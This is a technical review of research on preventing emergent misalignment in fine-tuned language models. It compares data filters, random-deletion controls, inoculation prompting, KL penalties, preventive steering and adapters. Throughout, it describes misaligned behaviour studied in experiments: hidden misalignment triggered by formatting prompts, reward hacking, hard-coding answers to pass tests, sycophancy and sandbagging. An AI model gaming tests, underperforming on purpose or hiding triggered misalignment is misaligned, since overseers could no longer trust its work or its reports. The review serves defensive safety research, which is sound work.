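Milder prompts can also reveal hidden misalignment. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and harmless conversations. When a fifth of the data was insecure code, the model gave almost no misaligned answers to the usual questions. When they added a system prompt to format answers as Python strings, which resembles the training data, the rate rose to 22.3%. They found similar hidden misalignment after further training on harmless data and after inoculation prompting, but did not test early stopping. A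 checkpoint trained on only a fifth of the insecure examples could plausibly have the same weakness, especially given the results for Qwen3-235B.

### Early stopping against other defences

Schreiber and Goldstein tested no defence other than early stopping. They concede that concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT), which suppresses selected internal concepts during training, offers a better trade-off between safety and task performance on the two models its developers tested. They argue for early stopping because it needs no model-specific work, whereas CAFT requires someone to identify and interpret the relevant features of each model. They also tested early stopping on much larger models than those used to test CAFT.

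Research on other defences has the same gap. Kaczér and colleagues compared five types of defence, and Ustaomeroglu and Qu compared BLOCK-EM with four alternatives. Neither main comparison includes an early-stopped model or plain fine-tuning at a lower learning rate.

Some of Kaczér and colleagues' results would nevertheless be hard to match with an earlier checkpoint. They added harmless conversations to the medical data, equal to 5% of its size. They chose examples that misaligned models predicted much worse than the aligned model did, and left out refusals. Misaligned answers to general questions fell from 19.8% to 1.5%, while bad answers to medical questions stayed at about 52%, so the model had still learned the narrow task. Even randomly chosen harmless conversations lowered the rate of misaligned answers to general questions to 4.4% without reducing the bad medical answers.

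Each of these figures comes from a single run on a 7-billion-parameter model, but they suggest that adding data can separate the narrow behaviour from the broad one in a case where stopping early mostly can't. One BLOCK-EM setting also separated the two, reducing emergent misalignment by 93% and the intended narrow behaviour by only about 4%, averaged over six kinds of harmful data. Under-learning probably doesn't explain either result. However, Dubiński and colleagues found that a model that passes the usual questions after training on mixed data may still be misaligned when a prompt resembles the harmful examples.

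## Do data filters beat deleting the same number of examples at random?

On broad instruction sets such as Alpaca and Dolly, the better filters make models much safer than deleting the same number of examples at random does. On more specialised data, the advantage is usually smaller and sometimes close to zero. In one experiment with ordinary chat data, random deletion left GPT-4.1 less misaligned than the filter did.

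### How a filter scores examples

Many filters look for training examples that resemble harmful answers inside the model, even when the text looks harmless. *Layer-Aware Representation Filtering* (Li, Li et al., 2025) describes a typical method, LARF. A language model processes text in a stack of layers, each of which produces a long list of numbers (activations) for every token. To find the layer with the most influence on refusals, Li and colleagues scaled each layer's weights up and down by 10% and 20%. After each change, they counted how many of 110 harmless but alarming-sounding instructions (about ways to "kill time", for example) the model refused. In Llama 3 8B, layer 13 had the largest effect.

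They then took 100 harmful requests, each paired with a harmful answer and with a refusal, and averaged that layer's activations for the harmful answers and for the refusals. Each training example gets the score

$$\text{score} = \cos(r,\, r_{\text{unsafe}}) - \cos(r,\, r_{\text{safe}})$$

where $r$ is the example's activations at its last token, $r_{\text{unsafe}}$ and $r_{\text{safe}}$ are the two averages, and the cosine is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction. An example with a similarity of 0.6 to the harmful answers and 0.5 to the refusals scores 0.1. The filter ranks all the examples and deletes those with the highest scores.

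Two later filters are both called DataShield. *DataShield: Safety-degrading Data Filtering for LLM Benign Instruction Fine-Tuning* (June 2026) estimates how far each training answer would push the model from refusing towards complying. *DataShield: Uncovering Risky Fine-Tuning Data Across LLMs Through Consensus Subspace Alignment* (Wu, Qi and colleagues, July 2026) replaces each of LARF's two averages with 16 directions. It measures what share of an example's activations lies along the unsafe directions and what share lies along the safe ones. It then averages the difference between the two shares over three models, so that a provider can filter a dataset once and reuse it for other models.

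Chen and colleagues instead use a language model to summarise the patterns in a dataset and forecast how likely fine-tuning is to make each of a list of failure modes, such as deception or sycophancy (flattering the user), more common. A classifier then deletes the examples that show a predicted behaviour, and the process repeats until no forecast is above the level for harmless data. Given one case in which a failure mode emerged and one in which it did not, the forecaster assigns a higher probability to the case in which it emerged about 80% of the time.

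### Which examples, how many, and how many steps

Filtering a dataset changes which examples remain, but it also reduces their number and, if the number of epochs is fixed, the number of training steps. A control run on a random subset of the same size has the same number of examples and steps, so any difference in safety between the two runs comes from which examples the filter removed or from chance.

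Deleting the same number of examples at random does not control for the amount of text removed. For Llama 3, the 1,000 Alpaca examples with the highest LARF scores have answers averaging 354 tokens, compared with 138 for the whole dataset. Deleting them therefore removes about 2.6 times as much answer text as deleting 1,000 random examples. Some of a filter's advantage could come from training on fewer tokens.

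Papers on data selection also use the word "random" for several different baselines:

| Random baseline | Compared with | What the comparison tests |
|---|---|---|
| The dataset minus a random fifth | The dataset minus the highest-scoring fifth | Whether filtering is better than just using less data |
| Only 1,000 random training examples | Only the 1,000 highest-scoring or lowest-scoring examples | Whether the scores predict harm |
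| Random safety examples | Equally many safety examples chosen by a rule | Whether it matters which safety examples a model learns from |

A filter can add little in practice even if its scores pass the test. The scores may correctly identify the most and least damaging examples, but deleting a fifth of a large dataset may still leave many damaging examples behind.

### Large gains on Alpaca and Dolly

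Wu and colleagues ran the random-deletion control on four models that had played no part in scoring the data. They deleted 20% of the examples, trained for one epoch with LoRA, and had GPT-4o judge the answers to HEx-PHI's harmful requests. The harmful-response rates are averages over several training runs:

| Model | Data | No deletion | Random 20% deleted | Highest-scoring 20% deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
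| Phi-3-medium | Alpaca | 62.0% | 59.1% | 17.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | Alpaca | 32.1% | 29.5% | 11.4% |
| Gemma-2-27B | Alpaca | 44.1% | 41.8% | 16.1% |
| Gemma-3-12B | Alpaca | 24.2% | 22.1% | 8.8% |
| Phi-3-medium | Dolly | 64.5% | 61.8% | 19.1% |
| Qwen3-4B | Dolly | 34.6% | 27.2% | 7.6% |
| Gemma-2-27B | Dolly | 55.1% | 42.3% | 10.2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | Dolly | 31.2% | 22.7% | 5.5% |

On Alpaca, random deletion achieves only 6% to 14% of the filter's improvement. On Dolly it achieves 27% to 33% on three of the models, so comparing the filter only with unfiltered training would noticeably overstate the value of the filter's scores. Random deletion still leaves most of the filter's gain unexplained in every case. When Wu and colleagues trained all the weights instead of using LoRA, random deletion had almost no effect (33.5% without deletion and 33.2% with it, for Qwen3-4B on Alpaca), while the filter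 still lowered the rate to 12.2%.

They also varied the share of data deleted, which gives a stronger test of whether less training could explain the gain. Random deletion of 80% of the data leaves only a fifth of the training steps, and it did reduce harm considerably. Phi-3-medium's rate fell to 33.1%. Yet deleting only 10% of the data with the filter was often safer:

| Model | Filter deletes 10% | Random deletion of 60% | Random deletion of 80% |
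|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-medium | 28.7% | 38.2% | 33.1% |
| Qwen3-4B | 18.3% | 22.4% | 16.1% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 24.2% | 32.7% | 26.1% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 14.2% | 15.1% | 10.4% |

For all four models, training on filtered data for 90% of the original steps thus gives a safer model than training on random data for 40%, so fewer steps can't explain the result. Deleting longer answers probably can't either, because even if the deleted tenth had answers 2.6 times the average length, the filtered data would keep about three-quarters of the answer text.

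Where Wu and colleagues could measure it, the filtered models also learned their task at least as well as the models trained after random deletion. After training on CodeAlpaca, a set of programming instructions, the filtered models had harmful-response rates of 20% to 35%, compared with 28% to 48% after random deletion, and all four scored slightly higher on a coding test. On mathematics data, the filtered models were also safer and slightly more accurate, although harm was already low with random deletion, at below 3% for three of the four models.

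### Random masking

A variant of Wu and colleagues' method keeps every example but excludes the riskiest fifth of the answer segments from the loss. Those segments remain in the model's input during training, but the model is not trained to produce them. As a control, Wu and colleagues excluded the same number of segments at random.

Random masking did not reliably protect the models. On Alpaca, it raised the harmful-response rate of three of the four models, for example from 24.2% to 28.1% on Gemma-3-12B. The targeted masks lowered Gemma-3-12B's rate to 8.4%.

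This control also exposed a weakness in TOSS, an older method that masks individual tokens. When Wu and colleagues transferred its masks from another model, Gemma-3-12B had a harmful-response rate of 33.6% on Alpaca, higher than with random masking or no masking. Transferred TOSS masks also did worse than random ones on Qwen3-4B. When TOSS used the target model itself to choose tokens in Dolly, the rates were about 20% on all four models, well below those for random masking. A filter may therefore beat random selection on the model it was built for but do worse than random selection on another.

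### What the filters keep

The examples that Wu and colleagues' filter rates as risky are often harmless lists, such as signs that a partner is cheating. One low-risk example answers a question about recurring dreams by first explaining that a computer model does not dream. Deleting the risky examples raises the share of remaining answers that decline part of a request or correct its premise, so the filter may work partly by turning an ordinary dataset into mild safety training.

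Li and colleagues provide some support for this. They trained models on 1,000 Alpaca examples, chosen by LARF score or at random, and tested them on HarmBench, another collection of harmful requests. Before fine-tuning, Llama 3 8B answered 9.5% of the requests harmfully. That rose to 35.5% after training on the highest-scoring examples and 15.0% after random ones, and fell to 0.0% after the lowest-scoring ones.

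The lowest-scoring answers are short, averaging 47 tokens, so the model trained on less text. But training less can at best leave a model about as safe as it was at the start. A fall from 9.5% to zero means the selected examples taught the model to refuse more, or to give answers too brief to contain anything harmful. Testing the model on harmless requests would show whether it had also become less useful.

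### A filter without the control

In the main experiment of the June *DataShield* paper, the researchers delete the riskiest 2,000 of 10,000 examples from Alpaca or Dolly. They compare the result with other filters and with no filtering, but the paper doesn't test deleting 2,000 examples at random. Its random baseline is a separate run on 1,000 random examples, which the researchers use to check whether their scores predict harm.

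Putting the two experiments side by side gives an informal test of a cruder alternative, which is to train on much less data. The table shows harmful-response rates on HarmBench, with Llama Guard 3 as judge:

| Model | Data | All 10,000 | 8,000 after filtering | 1,000 at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Alpaca | 21.5% | 5.5% | 18.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | Dolly | 77.5% | 56.5% | 20.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Alpaca | 47.5% | 14.5% | 14.0% |
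| Llama 3.1 8B | Dolly | 80.0% | 37.5% | 13.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Alpaca | 51.5% | 12.5% | 9.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Dolly | 83.5% | 48.0% | 10.5% |

The small random set produced the safer model in five of the six cases. The differences are small on Alpaca and very large on Dolly. Every run used three epochs and the same batch size, so the models trained on 1,000 examples took an eighth as many steps as those trained on filtered data. They probably also learned less, but the paper does not report task performance for either group. A provider that needs only a little adaptation might still prefer 1,000 random Dolly examples to 8,000 filtered ones.

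Models trained on less data were sometimes less safe. On DirectHarm4, a test of 400 harmful requests, Llama 3 8B had a harmful-response rate of 36.8% after training on 1,000 random Alpaca examples and 23.8% after training on 10,000. The unfiltered figures for Qwen2.5 on Dolly need checking, because on all three safety tests they are identical to the figures for Llama 3 on Dolly with a different filter, which suggests a copying error.

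### Small gains on specialised data

Li and colleagues tested LARF as a filter on programming, medical and mathematics datasets of 10,000 examples each. Every filter deleted 2,000 examples, and the random baseline, averaged over three runs, appears to have deleted the same number. GPT-4o rated the answers to DirectHarm4 on a five-point scale, and only answers with the worst rating counted as harmful.

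Across three models and three datasets, models gave harmful responses less often with LARF than with random deletion in eight of nine comparisons, and equally often in the other. The difference averaged only 2.7 points. It was largest for Llama 3 8B on the programming data, where the harmful-response rate was 22% with LARF and 28% with random deletion. With 400 test requests, that 6-point difference is about two standard errors. The consistent direction makes chance an unlikely explanation, but a provider would notice little difference on the mathematics data, where LARF's advantage never exceeded 0.75 points. Task performance was similar with both methods throughout.

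Two older filters did no better than random deletion in many of these comparisons. SEAL, which trains a separate model to rank the data, had a higher harmful-response rate than the random baseline in four of nine. Bi-Anchoring, which compares each example's gradient with those of harmful and safe examples, had a higher rate than the baseline in three of nine. On medical data, Llama 3.1 8B had a harmful-response rate of 11% with random deletion, 18% with SEAL and 20.5% with Bi-Anchoring.

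In Wu and colleagues' Alpaca experiment, LARF lowered Phi-3-medium's rate to 26.3%, against 59.1% for random deletion. That is a 33-point advantage, compared with an average of 2.7 points on specialised data, so the training data or the set-up probably matters a great deal. Alpaca and Dolly contain many open-ended questions with long answers, which both DataShield papers and Li and colleagues associate with high risk scores. A filter has fewer high-risk examples to find among medical questions with short answers. Li and colleagues also trained only two of the weight matrices in each layer on the specialised data, which may itself have limited the damage. They give no figures for training on that data without deletion, so it is unclear how much harm any filter could have prevented.

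### A mixed result on chat data

Chen and colleagues examined the question most directly. They took 1,000 conversations from UltraChat, a general chat dataset, all of which had passed OpenAI's moderation filter for fine-tuning data. Their forecasting filter deleted 244 of them. For comparison, they deleted 244 conversations at random from the full set and fine-tuned with the same settings.

To measure misalignment, they asked each model 200 multiple-choice questions for each of 15 failure modes, 20 times per question. One of the four options in each question was misaligned. The score is the rise in how often the model chose that option after fine-tuning, averaged over the failure modes, with any fall counted as zero. The table gives the score in percentage points:

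| Model | No deletion | Random deletion of 244 | Filter deletes 244 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 2.05 | 4.08 | 0.92 |
| Nemotron-3-Super-120B | 1.30 | 1.71 | 1.04 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.28 | 0.73 | 1.17 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | at most 0.02 | at most 0.02 | at most 0.02 |

Chen and colleagues found that the filter did better than random deletion on Qwen3.5-4B and Nemotron, but worse on GPT-4.1. Random deletion still did better on GPT-4.1 when they had the forecaster make a second, independent selection. They conclude that choosing the right examples does not explain the reduction on every model, and they have no tested explanation for the opposite result on GPT-4.1.

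Chance may explain much of these results. On each of the first three models in the table, random deletion changed the score more than the filter did. It doubled the score on Qwen3.5-4B, although removing a random quarter of the data should leave the mix of conversations about the same. A change of that size suggests scores vary widely with the random draw or the training run. Chen and colleagues give only one figure per model for random deletion, so both the filter's clearest win and its loss could look different with several draws.

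The effects are also tiny. Filtering lowered the score by more than half a point only on Qwen3.5-4B, and Chen and colleagues regard a shift of roughly half a point as too small to matter in practice. In longer simulated conversations, a judge model rated how concerning GPT-4.1's behaviour was on a scale from 1 to 10. The average was 2.95 without deletion, 2.91 with the filter and 3.04 after randomly deleting half the data. The filter's advantage over no deletion was indistinguishable from zero. Its advantage over random deletion was only just distinguishable from zero, but random deletion removed twice as many conversations as the filter did.

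Chen and colleagues gave the filter more bad data to remove by replacing 100 of the 1,000 conversations with sycophantic business advice. Filtering then reduced misalignment by 26% on Qwen3.5-4B and 59% on Nemotron, while randomly deleting half the data did not help. This is expected, because random deletion leaves the harmful share at about 10% however much it removes, while a filter that recognises the bad advice can reduce that share almost to zero.

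However, its success depends on recognising the problem. In another test, half of a 1,000-example dataset was harmless, a quarter was sycophantic advice and a quarter was sandbagging (deliberately poor work) on programming tasks. With the forecaster's help, the classifier caught 21% of the sandbagging examples, up from 2% without it. Its overall scores imply that it deleted about 300 examples, nearly all of them correctly. Deleting 300 examples at random would have caught about 30% of the sandbagging. The filter removed sycophancy very well, but it left sandbagging as a larger share of the data than before (about 28%, up from 25%).

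### Choosing safety examples

Researchers also select safety data, hoping that a well-chosen set will protect a model better or that a small set will protect it as well as a large one. To credit the selection rule with any gain, they need to compare it with training on a random set of safety examples of the same size. *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* (Hsiung, Pang and colleagues, 2025) includes this control.

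They trained Llama 2 base models, which had no safety training, on instruction-following data mixed with refusals of harmful requests. They chose the refusals that were most similar to the user's later fine-tuning data, the least similar, or a random set. They hypothesized that refusals resembling that data would be the easiest to overwrite.

The headline result, a difference of up to 10.33 points in the harmful-response rate after fine-tuning, compares the most similar refusals with the least similar. It comes from fine-tuning the 13-billion-parameter model on chat summaries, where the rate was 80.3% with the most similar refusals, 76.3% with random ones and 70.0% with the least similar. Choosing dissimilar refusals therefore lowered the harmful-response rate by 6.3 points compared with choosing at random. Across all 16 comparisons without an added defence, the median gain over random was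 about two points, and in one case the random set was three points safer. The reported percentages are consistent with a test of 300 requests, which would make the standard error of a difference about four points near a rate of 50%.

The number of safety examples had a larger and more consistent effect than selecting them by similarity. Before fine-tuning, the 7-billion-parameter model answered 63.3% of harmful requests harmfully with no safety examples, 21.7% with 1,000 randomly chosen refusals and 6.7% with 5,000. Selection by similarity changed these rates by less than half a percentage point. After fine-tuning on Alpaca, the rate was 56.3% with 1,000 randomly chosen refusals, 41.3% with 5,000 and 32.3% with the full set of about 7,700. The best selection of 5,000 reached 39.7%, so using all the refusals worked better than selecting 5,000 of them.

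Adding safety examples during fine-tuning helped even more. When Hsiung and colleagues mixed ordinary safety examples into the chat-summary data, at 3% of its size, the rate for the model with 5,000 random refusals fell from 36.7% to 3.3%. The rate for the model with the least similar refusals fell to 2.0%, which is lower than with random refusals by about four answers in 300.

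## Do some methods work by blocking learning altogether?

Some methods do block learning, at least on some tasks. Kaczér and colleagues found that a penalty that removed more than 90% of emergent misalignment also stopped the model from learning three unfamiliar arithmetic tasks. Inoculation prompting, which asks for the unwanted behaviour during training and drops the request at test time, is harder to judge. In some experiments it suppresses only the unwanted behaviour, but in others it also weakens the skill the researchers wanted to teach.

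### The idea behind inoculation prompting

Two groups introduced the method in October 2025, in papers that share the title *Inoculation Prompting*. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues demonstrated it on school mathematics problems whose answers they had rewritten in Spanish and in capital letters. After fine-tuning on these answers, GPT-4.1 also used Spanish and capitals in general conversation. They then put the instruction "You always speak in Spanish." before every training example and left it out of the test. The model answered in English but still often wrote in capitals. When the instruction was about capitals instead, the model answered in Spanish and almost never used capitals.

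Their explanation is that the instruction makes the Spanish answers less surprising. A model that normally answers in English has to change a lot before it predicts Spanish. If an instruction already makes Spanish answers likely, training puts less pressure on the model to change its general behaviour.

The loss function shows why. If the model gives a token probability $p$, the loss on that token is $-\log p$. Its gradient with respect to the token's logit $z$ (the raw score behind the probability) is

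$$\frac{\partial(-\log p)}{\partial z} = -(1-p)$$

Suppose the instruction raises the probability of a Spanish opening word from 1% to 95%. The gradient shrinks from 0.99 to 0.05, so the word pushes the model towards Spanish about 20 times less. The push towards capitals remains, because the instruction doesn't mention them. The two traits are harder to separate in real text, since a capitalised Spanish word has both at once, and the Spanish instruction did impair GPT-4.1's learning of capitals.

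To test the explanation, Tan and colleagues first trained Qwen2.5-7B to associate otherwise meaningless system prompts with behaviours. It learned to write in capitals when the prompt was "You are Alice." and in Spanish when it was "You are Bob." Prompts that relied on these associations worked as inoculation after this training but not before. Their wording did not change, so the effect must depend on what the prompt leads the model to do.

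The method also reduced emergent misalignment. Adding the system prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant." during training greatly reduced it in models trained on insecure code, reward hacking (satisfying the letter of a test instead of doing the task) and odd tastes, such as liking out-of-tune recorder solos. Without the prompt, the models still showed the narrow behaviour they were trained on, so the prompt hadn't simply blocked learning.

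Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues tried the method in four other settings: cheating on programming tests, a misleading pattern in restaurant reviews, sycophancy about mathematics, and toxic replies on Reddit. In the programming experiment, they trained the base version of Qwen-2-7B on solutions that all cheated by hard-coding the answer to the visible test. When they added instructions asking for such cheating, the trained model cheated less. With two of the four instructions, it also wrote correct solutions more often than before training. It had presumably learned the answer format and syntax from the cheating examples, so the method had not blocked learning altogether.

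Wichers and colleagues also found that instructions which elicit more of the bad behaviour from the untrained model tend to inoculate better, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90 in four cases. However, none of their instructions made the Qwen-2 base model cheat before training, yet some still worked well on it. Reduced surprise at the start of training can't explain why those instructions worked. The model may have learned the link between instruction and cheating during training.

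The protection may also weaken with more training steps. Wichers and colleagues saw signs of this in preliminary experiments on the programming and Reddit data. They suspect that training gradually overrides the model's original understanding of the instruction.

### Tying everything to the prompt

A model trained with a fixed prompt can tie its new behaviour to that prompt, a side effect that placebo prompts control for. This can affect everything the model learns, including the skills its developer wants to keep. Riché and Warncke call the effect conditionalisation in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, and they looked for it in seven set-ups adapted from the two inoculation papers.

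In one of these, Riché and Warncke used training answers to about 10,000 instructions that were meant to be both French and playful, treating French as the wanted trait and playfulness as the unwanted one. Training with the fixed inoculation prompt "Give a playful response to the following message:" weakened both traits at test time. Placebo prompts unrelated to French or playfulness also suppressed some traits partly or fully.

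Riché and Warncke then replaced the fixed prompt with thousands of rephrasings, so the model had no single sentence to rely on. Most of the French came back, but playfulness rose only slightly. This suggests that the fixed prompt had suppressed the French by conditionalisation, but that much of its effect on playfulness was genuine inoculation.

The model that wrote the example's training answers used French only about three-quarters of the time, so the fine-tuned model could not learn the trait fully. Each result in the post also comes from a single training run, so some of the differences between prompts may be due to chance.

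Rephrasing usually did less well elsewhere. On insecure code it removed the whole reduction in emergent misalignment, and on reward hacking it removed most of it. The table gives Riché and Warncke's own ratings of the evidence:

| Set-up | Placebo prompts suppress some traits | Inoculation prompts also reduce the wanted trait | Rephrasing restores some of the wanted trait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs of styles, such as French and playful | Strong | Strong | Strong |
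| Spanish and capitals | No, the opposite on chat questions | Strong | Strong |
| Bad medical advice | Moderate | Strong | Strong |
| Insecure code | Moderate | Strong | Strong |
| Reward hacking | Moderate | Strong | Strong |
| Cheating on programming tests | Inconclusive | Inconclusive | Inconclusive |
| Toxic Reddit replies | Moderate | Moderate | Inconclusive |

Even a change between two neutral prompts had an effect. Among models trained on insecure code, those trained with Qwen's default system prompt and tested with "You are a helpful assistant." showed significantly less emergent misalignment than those trained and tested with the same prompt. Without this control, researchers could mistake the default prompt for a defence.

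It is unclear how much of inoculation's benefit comes from conditionalisation. Rephrasing can't settle this, because it may slow down genuine inoculation as well as reduce conditionalisation, and either effect could bring back the unwanted behaviour. Riché and Warncke say they can't quantify the share, which seems to depend heavily on the set-up. They still think that inoculation prompting acts mainly on the unwanted trait when it works well.

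Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues, in *Don't Inoculate Everything*, trace the problem to giving all the examples the same prompt. The training data then doesn't show which traits the model should have by default and which only on request. An earlier experiment by Tan and colleagues fits this explanation. They trained GPT-4.1 on mathematics answers, half in Spanish and half in French, and put an instruction to use Spanish before only the Spanish ones. The model then reliably answered in French, the language it had seen without an instruction.

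### When the prompt leaves nothing to learn

An inoculation prompt can also instruct the model to produce exactly what the training answers contain. If the model follows that instruction well, it predicts those answers from the start. The loss can then barely fall, so the model learns neither the wanted behaviour nor the unwanted one.

Riché and Warncke suspect that prompts blocked learning altogether in several of their own experiments. On insecure code, a prompt describing general malice did not reduce emergent misalignment, but a prompt asking for insecure code did. The second prompt describes the whole training task, so it may have worked by leaving little to learn. They suspect the same of the prompts that asked for harmful medical advice and for reward hacking. In the programming set-up, a prompt that described the complete cheating strategy also suppressed the trait the model was meant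 to learn, which they consider closer to blocking all learning than to inoculation.

Small gradients alone don't prove that learning has stopped. AdamW rescales gradients, so it can keep taking normal-sized steps when all of them shrink together. Better evidence comes from testing the finished model with and without the training prompt, since the possible explanations predict different results:

| Explanation | Wanted skill without the prompt | Unwanted behaviour with the prompt restored |
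|---|---|---|
| Selective inoculation | Learned | May return |
| Conditionalisation | Weak | Returns |
| Nothing left to learn | Weak | No worse than in the original model with the same prompt |

A prompt such as "You are a malicious, evil assistant." can make a model misbehave even before fine-tuning. Without a comparison with the original model, researchers could mistake the prompt's effect for something the model learned in fine-tuning.

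Dubiński and colleagues made this comparison with harmless prompts. They trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the malicious-assistant prompt, then tested it with system prompts such as "You are a direct, honest assistant". It gave misaligned answers, while the original GPT-4.1 and a version trained on secure code did not when given the same prompts. Fine-tuning had therefore taught the inoculated model something harmful, so blocked learning can't be the full explanation in this case. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) adds that prompts that bring back more of the suppressed behaviour also produce internal activations closer to those from the inoculation prompt.

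### Evidence from placebo prompts

A model's behaviour can become conditional on a placebo prompt as easily as on a meaningful one. If the meaningful prompt protects better, the extra protection must come from its content.

The placebo that failed in Tan and colleagues' test on insecure code closely resembled one of their effective prompts. It replaced a statement that the model's code often contained a subtle error with one that users often ask for code. Wichers and colleagues likewise found that unrelated instructions, such as "Do not write any code in C#", did much worse than instructions to cheat.

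These results are hard to reconcile with conditionalisation as the main explanation, at least in those experiments. Riché and Warncke's placebos were sometimes much more effective, but their experiments used weaker models than GPT-4.1 and different prompts. One ineffective placebo doesn't show that every irrelevant sentence would fail, so it is safer to test several.

*Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* addresses the question more directly, using three 6.9-billion-parameter models, two of them pretrained on data chosen to encourage aligned behaviour. Strong inoculation prompts lowered emergent misalignment from 6.6–7.3% to 0.2–0.3%, and their effect was equivalent across the models to within 3 percentage points. Prompts that asked for the unwanted trait reduced misalignment more than placebo prompts did.

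Part of the protection also remained when the researchers kept the inoculation prompt at test time. If the model had merely tied its misalignment to the prompt, all of that misalignment should have appeared with the prompt present. The result is good evidence that conditionalisation doesn't fully explain the protection. It doesn't exclude blocked learning by itself, because a model that had learned little from the harmful data would also be less misaligned with the prompt present. Evidence that the model had learned the narrow task would rule that out.

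For some behaviours, a model can misbehave less often without learning the right alternative. *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* rebuilt a test in which users propose wrong answers to problems about greatest common divisors. Inoculation prompts placed after the user's message reduced agreement with the wrong answers by 20.9 percentage points on average, and by as much as 55.3 points for one prompt. But the models corrected the user's mistake in fewer than 0.6% of responses in every condition. Many instead refused the task, gave no usable answer, or appeared to disagree while keeping the mistake. The experiment covered 16 prompts, two placements and four random seeds, so one badly chosen prompt can't explain the result.

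### Penalties, steering and added data

Kaczér and colleagues compared inoculation prompting with other ways of preventing emergent misalignment. One was a KL penalty, a cost for departing from the original model's output probabilities:

$$L = L_{\text{fine-tuning}} + \lambda\, D_{\text{KL}}(\theta, \theta_0)$$

Because the penalty was computed on the user's own training examples (with $\lambda = 0.1$), it resists any change, harmful or not, in how the model answers them.

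Preventive steering is closer to inoculation. The researchers compute the average difference between the model's activations when it follows an "evil" system prompt and when it behaves well. They add this "persona vector" to the activations during fine-tuning and remove it afterwards. Since the vector already pushes the model towards bad behaviour, fine-tuning puts less pressure on the weights to move that way. The remaining approach is to mix in harmless conversations, either random or selected, as in the medical-advice runs.

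The table averages Kaczér and colleagues' results for Qwen2.5-7B over four harmful datasets (code, legal, medical and security advice). The second column measures emergent misalignment. The third measures how well the model learned the narrow behaviour, with higher numbers meaning better learning. The last column gives average accuracy on three arithmetic tasks that give familiar operators new meanings (a plus sign might mean multiplication, for example), after separate training on those tasks.

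| Method | Misaligned answers to general questions | Misaligned answers in the trained field | Unfamiliar arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 18.8% | 35.7% | 34.0% |
| KL penalty | 1.6% | 19.2% | 0.3% |
| Preventive steering | 0.8% | 22.8% | 35.3% |
| Inoculation prompting | 11.5% | 34.6% | 35.6% |
| Random harmless data, 5% | 2.2% | 35.5% | 33.9% |
| Selected harmless data, 5% | 1.0% | 36.3% | 35.7% |

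With the KL penalty, the model scored 0%, 1% and 0% on the three arithmetic tasks, the same as before training. The penalty did not hurt arithmetic with the usual meanings, where the model scored 48.2%, compared with 37.0% after plain fine-tuning. It blocked learning specifically where the right answer conflicted with the one the model would usually give.

The complete failure is surprising for a penalty this weak. As a simplified case, suppose the original model is almost certain of the old answer and training is teaching it a new one. If $q$ is the new answer's probability, and the penalty measures divergence from the original probabilities to the new ones, the loss is approximately

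$$-\log q - \lambda \log(1-q)$$

This is lowest at $q = 1/(1+\lambda)$, or 91% for $\lambda = 0.1$. A fully trained model should therefore still prefer the new answer. The run may have ended too soon, or the penalty may have been stronger in practice than its coefficient suggests, for instance if the program summed it over many tokens. Training for longer would help distinguish slow learning from a permanent block.

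A more realistic task gave the opposite result. Kaczér and colleagues trained the model to answer questions in Faroese, a language with about 70,000 speakers. Its score rose from 0% to 41.6% with plain fine-tuning and to 44.6% with the KL penalty. Repeated runs confirmed that the penalty helped. One possible reason is that the original model was unsure of its Faroese answers, so it had no strong habits for the penalty to preserve. Kaczér and colleagues do not settle how much the penalty would hamper real tasks.

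Preventive steering did not block learning of the arithmetic or the Faroese, but it did block reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on its own answers and receives a reward for good ones. Ordinary reinforcement learning raised Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy on school mathematics from 66.3% to 90.7%. With weak steering, accuracy stayed at 66.0%, and with the strength used in the other experiments it fell to 38.3%. The added vector probably spoiled the answers the model was supposed to learn from. Inoculation prompting (91.0%) and added harmless data (91.3%) did not interfere with learning.

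In the table, inoculation prompting looks harmless but weak. Both effects were larger on the bigger Qwen2.5-32B. For the three kinds of advice, it reduced misaligned answers by 84% to 89% on general questions and by 31% to 53% in the trained field. The researchers tested without the inoculation prompt, so conditionalisation could explain part of both reductions. Selected harmless data reduced misaligned answers to general questions by a similar 78% to 90%, but reduced those in the trained field by only 8% to 13%.

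Most of these numbers come from single runs, so small gaps between methods mean little. But with the KL penalty, the 7B model loses almost half the narrow behaviour, far more than with any other penalty or data method except steering. An earlier checkpoint might show a similar trade-off.

### Wanted and unwanted traits on one plot

Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Inoculation Adapters* that a zero learning rate would also prevent emergent misalignment. To avoid rewarding methods that block learning, they trained on data that showed two traits together, such as speaking French and giving dangerous advice about extreme sports. They then plotted how much of each trait the model showed on unrelated questions. A good method keeps the wanted trait high and the unwanted one low.

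This test is stricter than checking whether a model still gives bad medical advice on medical questions. A method that stops everything from spreading beyond the training topic would pass that check, but it would score lower here because it would also stop the French from spreading.

Their own method puts the unwanted trait in a separate LoRA add-on instead of a prompt. They first train this add-on using examples that show only the unwanted trait, then freeze it and attach it to the model while they train a second one on the data with both traits. They then discard the first add-on and keep the second. Two variants include trainable gates that adjust how strongly the frozen add-on acts.

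Averaged over nine set-ups, these adapters gave the best observed trade-offs. The basic version suppressed the unwanted trait strongly but kept less of the wanted one than inoculation prompting or preventive steering did. One gated version kept about as much of the wanted trait as plain fine-tuning and suppressed the unwanted one about as much as steering did. A KL penalty did worst among the existing methods, even though the researchers picked the best of three strengths for each set-up. They applied it to neutral conversations rather than to the training examples, so it discouraged both traits from spreading instead of directly opposing the task.

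The averages have wide confidence intervals, and Riché and colleagues say that the size of the adapters' advantage is uncertain. Stronger suppression also often came with less of the wanted trait, as one would expect if the methods partly reduce learning. The plots show plain fine-tuning on the mixed data at only one setting. Runs with lower learning rates or fewer steps would show whether the weaker methods do any better than training less.

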